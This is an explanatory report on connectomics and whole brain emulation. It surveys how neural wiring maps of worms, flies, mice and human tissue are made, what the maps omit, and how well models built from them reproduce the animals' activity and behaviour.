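# Connectomics and the Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation

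## What is a connectome, and which brains have been mapped?

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system, or in part of one, and of the synapses between them. Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that makes these maps, mostly from electron-microscope images of preserved tissue. Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and then run a computer model that works by the same internal processes as the original. The first connectome, of a small worm with 302 neurons, was published in 1986. The largest finished one, of a male fruit fly, has about 550 times as many neurons, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion. The feasibility of emulation depends partly on whether researchers can map brains of that size and partly on how much of a brain's activity is determined by its wiring.

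### Neurons and synapses

Neurons are cells that signal electrically. In the textbook description, which fits mammals fairly well, a neuron collects inputs on branches called dendrites, sums them, and sends a brief pulse (a spike) down a long fiber called the axon. Fly neurons fit this description less well because their inputs and outputs are mixed along the same branches.

A synapse is a contact through which one neuron signals to another. At a chemical synapse, the first cell releases a neurotransmitter, which crosses a cleft about 10 to 20 nanometers wide and binds to receptors on the second cell. Depending on the transmitter and the receptor, this excites, inhibits or modulates the second cell. A gap junction is a direct electrical connection between two neurons. Neurons also communicate through neuromodulation, in which chemical signals such as neuropeptides, often spreading by diffusion,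 change how neurons and synapses respond. Synapses also form, disappear and change in strength. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity.

The 2026 review *Connectomes* argues for mapping brains by comparing them to a microprocessor, which no engineer could reverse-engineer without a wiring diagram. The analogy supports the claim that a wiring diagram is necessary. Emulation also requires knowing whether the diagram is sufficient, which the analogy does not show.

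### Simulation and emulation

The standard statement of the proposal is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs but not necessarily its internal workings, from an emulation, which reproduces the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

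Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabeling of states. Read strictly, these definitions would probably exclude brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system soon diverges from any copy that starts in a slightly different state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the original could have taken.

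The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

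The roadmap lists several assumptions, and the existing maps are most relevant to two of them. One is scale separation, which means that processes below some level of detail can be summarized without changing what happens above it. Lasers have this property, since physicists can predict how their light modes grow and decay without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths would replace the underlying chemistry, or lower, at the level of molecular concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is less likely to occur above the single neuron, and they cite experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

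The other assumption is that researchers can deduce function from a scan. According to the roadmap, emulation requires a database of parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but little insight into how a brain produces thought. A scan must therefore contain what the roadmap calls "information enabling structure to function mapping". If two synapses look identical under the microscope but behave differently in the living brain, the scan lacks that information, however sharp the image.

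### How researchers make a map

Mapping at this resolution destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then remove the brain and cut it. The cuts have to be very fine because the thinnest axons are 50 nanometers across or less.

Two recent fly projects used different methods to cut and image the tissue. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, presents a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord known as BANC. The team cut the specimen into 7,010 sections, collected them on film-coated tape and passed the tape through a transmission electron microscope. The resolution was 4 by 4 nanometers within a section and 45 nanometers between sections. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an account by the British research funder UKRI, describes how another team cut a male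 fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, then scanned the surface of each piece, removed a very thin layer and scanned again. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the 2025 preprint of that map by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, reports that seven microscopes ran for 13 months and yielded 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each a cube 8 nanometers on a side. Both projects imaged whole nervous systems at about the 5 by 5 by 50 nanometer resolution that experts at the roadmap's 2007 workshop decided an emulation would need.

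Software aligns the images into one volume. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports 21 million images for FlyWire, the 2024 map of a female fly's brain. Neural networks then trace the neurons by assigning each voxel to a cell. They sometimes separate a thin twig from its neuron or merge two neighboring cells, and a single wrong merger can attach hundreds of synapses to the wrong cell.

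Correcting these errors is called proofreading, and it accounts for most of the human labor. The main FlyWire paper, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), estimates that proofreading took 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is slightly under half an hour per neuron. BANC took 38.6 person-years, spread across 155 proofreaders over about three and a half years, and the male fly took 44 person-years.

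A separate set of networks finds synapses by detecting the release site on one cell and the receiving site on the other. For BANC, 87% of the synapses the software reported were real, and it found 78% of the real synapses. For the male fly, the figures are 82% and 81%. Fly neurons often contact the same partner many times, so these errors are less serious than they would be if each connection consisted of one synapse. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count two neurons as connected only when the software finds at least five synapses between them, which removes most false positives and leaves 2.7 million connections.

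The last step is to attach each synapse to a proofread neuron at both ends. Even "complete" connectomes, which have a complete set of neurons, lack many of these attachments. In FlyWire, 93.7% of the sending sites belong to an identified neuron but only 44.7% of the receiving sites do, because receiving sites sit mostly on tiny twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. About 42% of the detected synapses in FlyWire have an identified neuron at both ends, compared with 40% in the male fly and 18% in BANC.

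In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) tested how much missing twigs affect their map of a fly larva's brain by fully proofreading ten randomly chosen neurons. Of the connections, 74% stayed exactly the same, and most of the rest gained a few synapses. They argue that the missing twigs mainly add synapses to connections already on the map. This is reassuring about strong connections, but two thirds of the larva's connections consist of only one or two synapses, and these mostly differ between the left and right halves of the same brain. Winding and colleagues could not tell whether the differences come from reconstruction error or from chance in development. Losing these weak connections is tolerable in a study of how larvae in general work, but an emulation of one particular animal might need them.

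### What the images leave out

Electron micrographs show the shape of each cell, its nucleus and mitochondria, the location of its synapses and the small packets that hold transmitter. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the images contain minimal information about which transmitter a neuron uses, which receptors are on the receiving side, or how ion channels (the pores that make a cell more or less excitable) are distributed along its membrane. The images also don't show the strength of a synapse, so modelers commonly use the number of synapses between two neurons as a stand-in, which is reasonable if other things are equal.

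Researchers fill part of this gap by inference. The FlyWire team used a network that predicts which of six transmitters a neuron releases from how its synapses look. The predictions are accurate in aggregate but can be wrong for any given synapse. The team then assumed that each neuron releases only one of the six, though some fly neurons are known to release more than one. It also assumed that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. Whether a connection in the map is labeled excitatory or inhibitory therefore depends on a prediction and these two assumptions. Even for the worm, the usual excitatory and inhibitory labels are based more on transmitter identity than on electrical recordings.

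Gap junctions, or electrical synapses, are mostly absent from connectomes. Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped only chemical synapses, and say that mapping electrical ones will need a higher-resolution dataset. A wiring diagram also doesn't show the influence of neuromodulators such as neuropeptides, which can diffuse through the tissue and act on cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Plasticity is missing too, since a fixed brain shows the synapses at a single moment, without the rules by which they were changing.

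Expansion microscopy may supply some of the missing chemical information. The method swells the tissue so that details too small for a light microscope move far enough apart to see. Because light microscopes can detect fluorescent labels attached to particular proteins, the method could in principle map receptors and transmitters along with the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report effective resolutions of about 20 nanometers, enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. In small-scale demonstrations, researchers have also given neurons molecular barcodes that let software match broken fragments of the same cell without a human proofreader. Nearly all existing connectomes still rely on electron microscopy, and the fastest expansion methods have covered entire mouse brains only at lower resolution.

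### The maps so far

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was mapped first, in 1986, when White and colleagues pieced together a connectome from several animals. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a later revision, with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. Unlike the maps of other animals, the worm's includes these electrical connections. About ten more worm datasets now exist, covering both sexes and several stages of development, but no model built on them reproduces everything the animal does.

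Flies were mapped next. The larva's brain was the first from an insect, and FlyWire was the first map of an adult fly's brain. FlyWire stops at the neck, so it omits most of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into limb movements. BANC and the male fly map each include the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. The final version of the male map was published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, figures also given in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. The software detected 312 million synaptic connections. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives 125 million, which counts only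 the 40.1% with an identified neuron at both ends.

Only samples of mammalian brains have been mapped. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. This sample is especially valuable because its structural and functional data come from the same animal. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. The human sample, also about a cubic millimeter, is from the temporal cortex.

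| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (White et al.) | 1986 | 302 | 6,393 chemical, 890 gap junctions (later revision) | Whole nervous system, composite of several worms |
| Fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 | Whole brain; 75% of synaptic sites linked to a neuron |
| Female fly brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 | About 130 million detected, 54.5 million between identified neurons | Whole brain without nerve cord; 42% of synapses identified at both ends |
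| Human cortex sample | 2024 | About 16,000 | – | About 0.00008% of the brain; 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Mouse cortex sample | 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million detected | 0.2% of the brain; small fraction of neurons proofread |
| Female fly brain and nerve cord (BANC) | 2026 | 155,916 of about 160,000 | Order of 100 million | Outermost visual layer missing; 18% of synapses identified at both ends |
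| Male fly central nervous system | 2026 | 166,700 | 312 million detected, 125 million between identified neurons | Brain and nerve cord; 40% of synapses identified at both ends |

The human share in the table was recalculated for this report because Zanichelli and colleagues give two conflicting values, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. One cubic millimeter out of roughly 1.2 million is 0.00008%, so the first value is about right and the second is about eighty times too small.

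Each adult fly map describes one individual. Where FlyWire overlaps with an earlier partial map from another fly, the strong connections largely agree, so a map of one fly is a fair guide to others. The main neurons of the mushroom body, where flies store learned associations with smells, vary much more between flies.

The zebrafish larva will probably be the first vertebrate with a whole-brain connectome. By autumn 2025 several groups had imaged entire larval brains at synaptic resolution and finished the automated tracing, with proofreading under way. Janelia, the American research campus behind much of the fly work, has groups working on this. In September 2026 Google Research still described its work on fish and mice as ongoing. In mice, current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimeters, about 2% of the brain.

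### Data and cost

Mapping a mouse brain differs from mapping a fly brain mostly in volume. At 10 nanometers per voxel, a cubic millimeter holds 10¹⁵ voxels, or one petabyte at one byte per voxel. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would therefore take 0.5 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimeters would take 1.2 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 1 exabyte for the mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for the human. Their figures are around double these, which two bytes per voxel would explain. They also cite compression methods that shrink such data up to 128 times, which would reduce the one-byte estimates to about 4 petabytes for the mouse and 9 exabytes for the human.

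Proofreading scales worse. At FlyWire's pace, proofreading the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 17,000 person-years, and a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. These are underestimates, since mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than a fly's. No mammalian project can work this way, so they all depend on better automation. The newest tracing methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, which Zanichelli and colleagues judge to be enough to make full reconstruction of a cubic millimeter affordable.

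The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen sharply. In 2025 dollars, mapping the worm cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in all, while recent larval zebrafish projects cost around $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary published alongside the main report, marks $1 billion as the budget threshold for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.20 per neuron. Its trend line reaches roughly $1 per neuron by 2030.

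That extrapolation deserves some caution, because the price per neuron comes from animals with small neurons. By the summary's figures, a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so there is twenty times as much tissue per neuron to cut, image and store. Cost per cubic millimeter is a harder test of the extrapolation. The mouse budget allows $2 million per cubic millimeter, while the human budget, though a hundred times larger in total, allows about $83,000.

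## Why has the worm's wiring diagram not produced a working worm?

*C. elegans* is the natural test case for the idea that a connectome is enough to build a working model of an animal, because researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and a model of its 302 neurons runs on an ordinary computer. A real worm crawls, reverses, follows gradients of salt and temperature, searches for food when food runs out, sleeps, and learns which smells go with food or harm. The best-known whole-body models crawl, and one of them steers toward food, but none of them learns, and none covers the rest of these behaviors.

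### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is the most prominent attempt. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's purpose as understanding how the worm's behavior emerges from its physiology. *The OpenWorm Project*, a short summary of resources and plans, gives two long-term goals. The simulated worm's behavior should be statistically indistinguishable from that recorded in real worms under similar conditions, and the simulation should be a faithful biological model. A good simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense would meet the behavioral goal, while biological faithfulness comes closer to emulation.

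The software has two main parts. One program, c302, calculates the voltage of each neuron, then the voltage of the muscle cells and the calcium level inside them. A second program, Sibernetic, converts the calcium levels into forces that contract a soft body made of simulated particles. The body pushes against a simulated fluid or gel. Signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the model worm cannot sense its own posture or a touch on its skin.

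Sarma, Lee and colleagues reported in *OpenWorm* (2018) that the connectome in c302 could already drive the body, but they called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". The main obstacle was a lack of data on ion channels. Researchers measure how a channel behaves with a patch clamp, an electrode sealed onto a single cell, but they had done this for only a small minority of the worm's channels. OpenWorm's volunteers had to estimate the behavior of the rest from similar channels in other animals.

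Much of this work remained undone in February 2026, according to the project's roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026). The working model had 302 identical neurons, with four generic ion channels borrowed from measurements of muscle, as well as 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles for the body and its surroundings. The roadmap reports a match within 15% to real worms' speed, body curvature and wave frequency, but it also lists the software for checking this automatically as broken. The standard run covered 15 milliseconds, which is far too short for a single body bend, so it could not show a wave frequency. Distinct neuron types, neuropeptides and feedback from the body to the senses were still planned, with target dates in the second half of 2026.

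### Models fitted to recordings

BAAIWorm adds the sensory feedback that OpenWorm lacks. A team under Lei Ma at Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center published it in December 2024, building on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body. The simulated worm senses the food concentration around it, its neurons respond, 96 muscles bend the body, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the network has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometers long, with 14 types of ion channel. The center's announcement, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, gives 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe the full network as future work.

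The team knew from the connectome which neurons connect, but not how strongly. They matched five neurons to patch-clamp recordings and set the parameters of the others by functional group. They then optimized the weights and delays of the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium imaging, which tracks activity through a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell. The remaining mean squared error was 0.076, which is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the match was respectable but far from exact.

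The fitted worm, BAAIWorm, zigzags toward food, which is its only behavior. When the team removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well. BAAIWorm has simplified senses, and its connections stay fixed after fitting, so it cannot learn. It also has no neuropeptides, which Zanichelli and colleagues say were missing from every worm simulation as of September 2025.

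Newer models combine anatomy and fitting in other ways. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) and a related thesis, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, present modWorm, which joins the complete connectome to seven biophysical modules, including feedback from the body. The simulated worm crawls forward or backward in response to neural stimulation or outside forces. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) focuses on the premotor neurons, which help select the direction of movement. It takes its connections from the connectome and its physiological parameters from whole-brain imaging and electrical recordings. Given realistic input, it switches between forward and reverse states seemingly at random, much as real worms do.

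Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the fly's joints at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The hybrid walked convincingly, but all the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the connectome. The evidence for BAAIWorm is stronger, since it pairs worm neurons with a worm body and its team compared the model neurons' activity with recordings. Still, its crawl alone would not show that the fitted synapses resemble real ones.

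### Why one diagram allows many patterns of activity

Modelers need to fit parameters because a single wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity. Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose that each inhibits the other with strength w, each receives a constant input of 1, and activity cannot fall below zero. In a steady state, their activities x₁ and x₂ satisfy

x₁ = max(0, 1 − w·x₂) and x₂ = max(0, 1 − w·x₁).

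If the two neurons are equally active, each has activity 1/(1 + w). At w = 0.5 that is 0.67, and both neurons settle there wherever they start. At w = 2 it is 0.33, but this equal state is unstable. If one neuron becomes slightly more active, it suppresses the other, which then inhibits it less, and the difference grows until one neuron is at 1 and the other at 0. A small difference grows at a rate proportional to w − 1, so the behavior changes at w = 1. The same wiring diagram can therefore describe a pair that balances its activity or, if inhibition is strong enough, a switch that stores which neuron was more active.

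Synapse counts give modelers a rough idea of w, but in this example a fourfold error changes what the circuit does. The sign of a connection may also be uncertain. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009) used gene expression to make what they called a rough guess at the signs of the worm's synapses. They also judged their diagram to be only about 90% complete, with many gap junctions probably missing.

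Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in 2013 that a wiring diagram shows which circuits are possible but not which one is running, because neuromodulators determine that. Part of their evidence came from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives stomach rhythms in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have known its wiring for decades, but the same wiring can produce different rhythms when neuromodulators change the properties of its cells and synapses.

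In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified model of one of these rhythm circuits, varying the strengths of synapses and the properties of cells. They found that very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm. This could make emulation easier, since a copy may not need exactly the original's values. But a modeler who fits parameters to recorded activity may get a model that matches the recording but responds to a drug or an injury quite differently from the real circuit.

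Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how tightly a connectome constrains a network's activity. They gave an artificial "student" network the same wiring as a "teacher" network but left the properties of individual neurons unknown. Students that learned the teacher's task often did so with different internal activity. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons greatly improved predictions of the other neurons' activity. A connectome may therefore be much more useful with even limited recordings than by itself.

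### Stimulating neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues compared the worm's connectome with neural activity in living worms. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate one chosen neuron while a microscope recorded calcium in the rest of the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. Under strict statistical criteria, 1,310 of the tested pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or indirectly. The results were inconclusive for most of the other pairs, so 6% is a minimum.

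Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between neurons rose. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection. For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated signals traveling along every path in the connectome, using synaptic weights from anatomy and signs from gene expression. The simulation predicted the measured response sizes less accurately than assuming the same average response for every pair (R² below zero). Fitting the weights and signs to the data, without allowing new connections, improved the predictions, but they were still poor.

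Part of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides, which neurons package in dense-core vesicles and can release away from a synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and around 150 receptors for them. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release these vesicles. In the mutants, a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected, and the responses fit the anatomy somewhat better, though still poorly.

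The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the anatomical simulation predicted that three types of neuron would respond little or not at all when it was active. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but more weakly or less often in the mutants. The preprint *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022) reports a wider search, which found 53 pairs of neurons with a functional connection in normal worms but none in the mutants. These pairs make up about 4% of all functional connections, and they exclude pairs that use both synapses and peptides. Some vesicle-dependent signals took effect in under a second, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow modulators.

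Neuromodulators also affect the worm's behavior. In an MIT study of how worms navigate by smell, worms without the neuromodulator tyramine got stuck in reverse or failed to carry out a planned turn (summarized in Neuroscience News, *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*).

The atlas is a limited test because the worms were immobilized and less active than normal worms, and the microscope recorded slow calcium signals in the cell nucleus. Randi and colleagues also point out that diffusion may work unusually well in such a small animal, so fast peptide signals could matter less in mammals.

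Later work has narrowed the gap considerably. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a linear model with random noise, fitted to the stimulation data, that allows nonzero weights only where the connectome has a synapse. In worms not used for fitting, the model matched neurons' responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. It also accounted for responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several other neurons. Models with equally sparse but shuffled connections did much worse, and adding connections outside the connectome gave no improvement.

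This is strong evidence that the wiring matters, but it seems to conflict with the evidence on neuropeptides. The two may be compatible, because any neuron in the worm can reach any other in at most four steps, so the fitted weights may represent a peptide signal as a chain of synapses. Running the model on the mutant worms would test this explanation, because a model that represented peptide signals this way should predict responses that the mutants lack. In either case, the connectome supplied only the list of permitted connections, and their strengths came from experiments on living worms.

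### Three claims about what a scan must contain

People arguing about the worm often conflate three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the wiring diagram alone is enough to reproduce a brain's activity. A weaker claim is that a synapse-level scan would be enough if it also included molecular labels for transmitters, receptors, ion channels and peptides. The weakest is that brain structure would be enough if captured in finer detail, perhaps down to the concentrations and shapes of individual molecules.

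The evidence from the worm counts heavily against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough by itself. Synapse counts, combined with guesses about which synapses excite and which inhibit, predicted the measured responses poorly. Some signals passed between neurons without any synapse, and the successful models all took their parameters from recordings. OpenWorm's use of identical neurons is weaker evidence, because the project has barely been able to test them.

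Nobody has yet been able to test the claim about molecular labels. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that no molecularly annotated connectome existed for any animal in October 2025. The indirect evidence is mixed. For most of the 53 peptide-dependent pairs, Randi and colleagues could use existing data on gene expression and receptor binding to identify a peptide in the sending neuron and a matching receptor in the receiving one, which is the kind of information labels would supply. But the neuron AFD excites its partner AIY through peptides even though it also has the machinery to inhibit AIY through glutamate, and a list of the molecules present would not have shown which effect is stronger. A useful scan would probably also need to measure the amounts of these molecules, and modelers would need rules for converting amounts into strengths.

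The worm is not evidence against the claim about finer structure, because the failure of models without neuropeptides doesn't show that a model with every relevant molecule would fail. But the claim is hard to refute largely because it doesn't limit how fine the scan must be. Even if it is true, emulation would be impossible in practice if no microscope could capture the necessary detail across a whole brain.

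### The case for missing measurements

Supporters of emulation reply that the worm has not been emulated because researchers lack data and money, not because emulation is impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that researchers lacked electrical recordings from the worm's neurons. In 2018 OpenWorm had over 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central source of money. Schons calls OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable achievements for what they cost.

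A 2025 essay in Asterisk, *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, adds that the early projects came before the necessary tools. Patch clamping could reach only about three neurons at once, and the calcium indicators that made whole-brain recording practical appeared between 2013 and 2015. David Dalrymple, whose Nemaload project aimed to stimulate living worms' neurons with light thousands of times, expected in 2011 to be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012. Missing tools are a plausible explanation, and the success of models fitted to the atlas supports it. But Dalrymple's forecast is a reason for caution about newer ones, such as the suggestion in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (May 2026) that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years.

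In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed collecting the missing data systematically. They would perturb the worm's neurons and record the effects to find every neuron's input-output function, then use these functions to simulate the worm's full range of behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the plan assumes thousands of hours of experiments and has no public budget. They also describe a 2024 project by Simeon and colleagues that gives some idea of how much data is needed to predict neural activity. Artificial neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms predicted activity about 14 seconds ahead. If the trend holds, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A project that combined the connectome with systematic perturbation might need fewer, because those networks had no wiring diagram and only some of the recordings came from worms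 whose neurons had been stimulated with light.

Pooling data from so many animals assumes that they are nearly interchangeable, but as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Larger brains are harder still because light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimeter into tissue, so researchers cannot stimulate and record every neuron in a living mouse or human brain as they can in a transparent worm. The Asterisk essay proposes using small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and other indirect data. Haspel and colleagues' measurements would help with larger brains mainly if they made such predictions possible.

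## How much of a fly's behavior follows from its wiring?

Models built from the fly's wiring have made better predictions than those built from the worm's, with much less fitting. This is partly because most tests of fly models are easier. Randi and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each worm neuron would respond to another, whereas most fly studies test simpler predictions, such as whether activating a neuron makes the fly extend its feeding tube.

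### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one sums its inputs, gradually loses charge and spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. The voltage v and the synaptic input g follow two equations:

τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g and τₛ dg/dt = −g.

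The first pulls the voltage back toward its resting value, v₀ = −52 millivolts, over about 20 milliseconds (τₘ), while g pushes it away. The second makes the input fade over about 5 milliseconds (τₛ). At −45 millivolts the neuron spikes and resets. Its spike then changes g in each target neuron by

Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV,

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and s is +1 if the sender excites and −1 if it inhibits. The synapse counts come from the connectome, the signs from predicted transmitters, and the time constants from earlier fly studies. Only the 0.275 millivolts was free. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum. With these values, one synapse raises its target's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, so a single spike must arrive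 through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron.

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. The predictions covered which neurons respond to a taste, which trigger feeding and which the fly needs to feed, along with similar questions about grooming. Most were tested in a single screen, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 controls. The model predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and 10 did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be the source of the 95% figure in some later accounts.

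The screen was also the easiest part to get right, because only 14 of the 106 types caused the movement. Guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one free parameter. Some of its predictions were also new. For example, it predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. Researchers had previously thought these neurons might attract flies to low salt.

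Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. This may be why the model missed Phantom, an inhibitory neuron that triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model also missed Usnea, which seems to act through a neuropeptide. The model's predictions depend more on which neurotransmitters are assumed to excite or inhibit than on its free parameter. Changing the free parameter by 30% left accuracy at 85% or higher, but when glutamate was treated as excitatory, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

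### Training the parameters that a connectome leaves out

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome fixed the model's wiring but left 734 parameters free, such as how quickly each type responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. The team used deep learning to adjust these parameters until the network, together with an added decoder, could estimate motion in film clips. They trained it without recordings of neural activity, so they could test it against recordings from 26 published studies.

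They trained 50 versions of the network. The ten best, taken together, correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming. They also predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect the direction of motion. With random parameters instead of trained ones, the network still predicted the preference for brightening or dimming but did poorly on direction. That preference therefore follows largely from the wiring and the signs of its connections, while direction detection also depends on parameters that the connectome doesn't contain.

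Training did not fully determine those parameters. In one group of trained networks, the T4c neurons preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies, while in another they preferred downward motion. The two groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. A few recordings could distinguish the two groups, because two of T4c's input neurons also responded differently to light in each.

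### An untrained nervous system in a simulated body

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Shiu and colleagues to the nerve cord and connects it to a body. It applies the same equations and parameters to BANC without any training. The network has 172,433 cells, more than BANC's published neuron count, partly because it includes 6,404 glia and other non-neuronal cells.

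They first tested 15 pathways with known roles against criteria they had written down in advance, and seven passed. In each test they stimulated one group of neurons and measured the response of a target. They then repeated the test on a control copy of the network in which each neuron kept its number of connections and its signs but received random partners.

| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar triggers feeding; bitter suppresses it; two sets of looming detectors trigger the escape neuron; two steering pathways activate the legs on one side; a grooming command activates the front legs |
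| Partial or ambiguous (4) | The escape neuron drives its motor neuron only with an added connection; one steering neuron needs background activity; a walking command needs background activity and has the opposite effect to the one expected; a backward-walking command works, but the model cannot show direction |
| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; one type of looming detector on its own at low activity; two other visual pathways |

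Pathways in the model generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of their target's input synapses. The giant fiber, an escape neuron, supplies only 0.5% of its motor neuron's input through chemical synapses, but in a real fly, gap junctions also connect the two cells. The signal passed once Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

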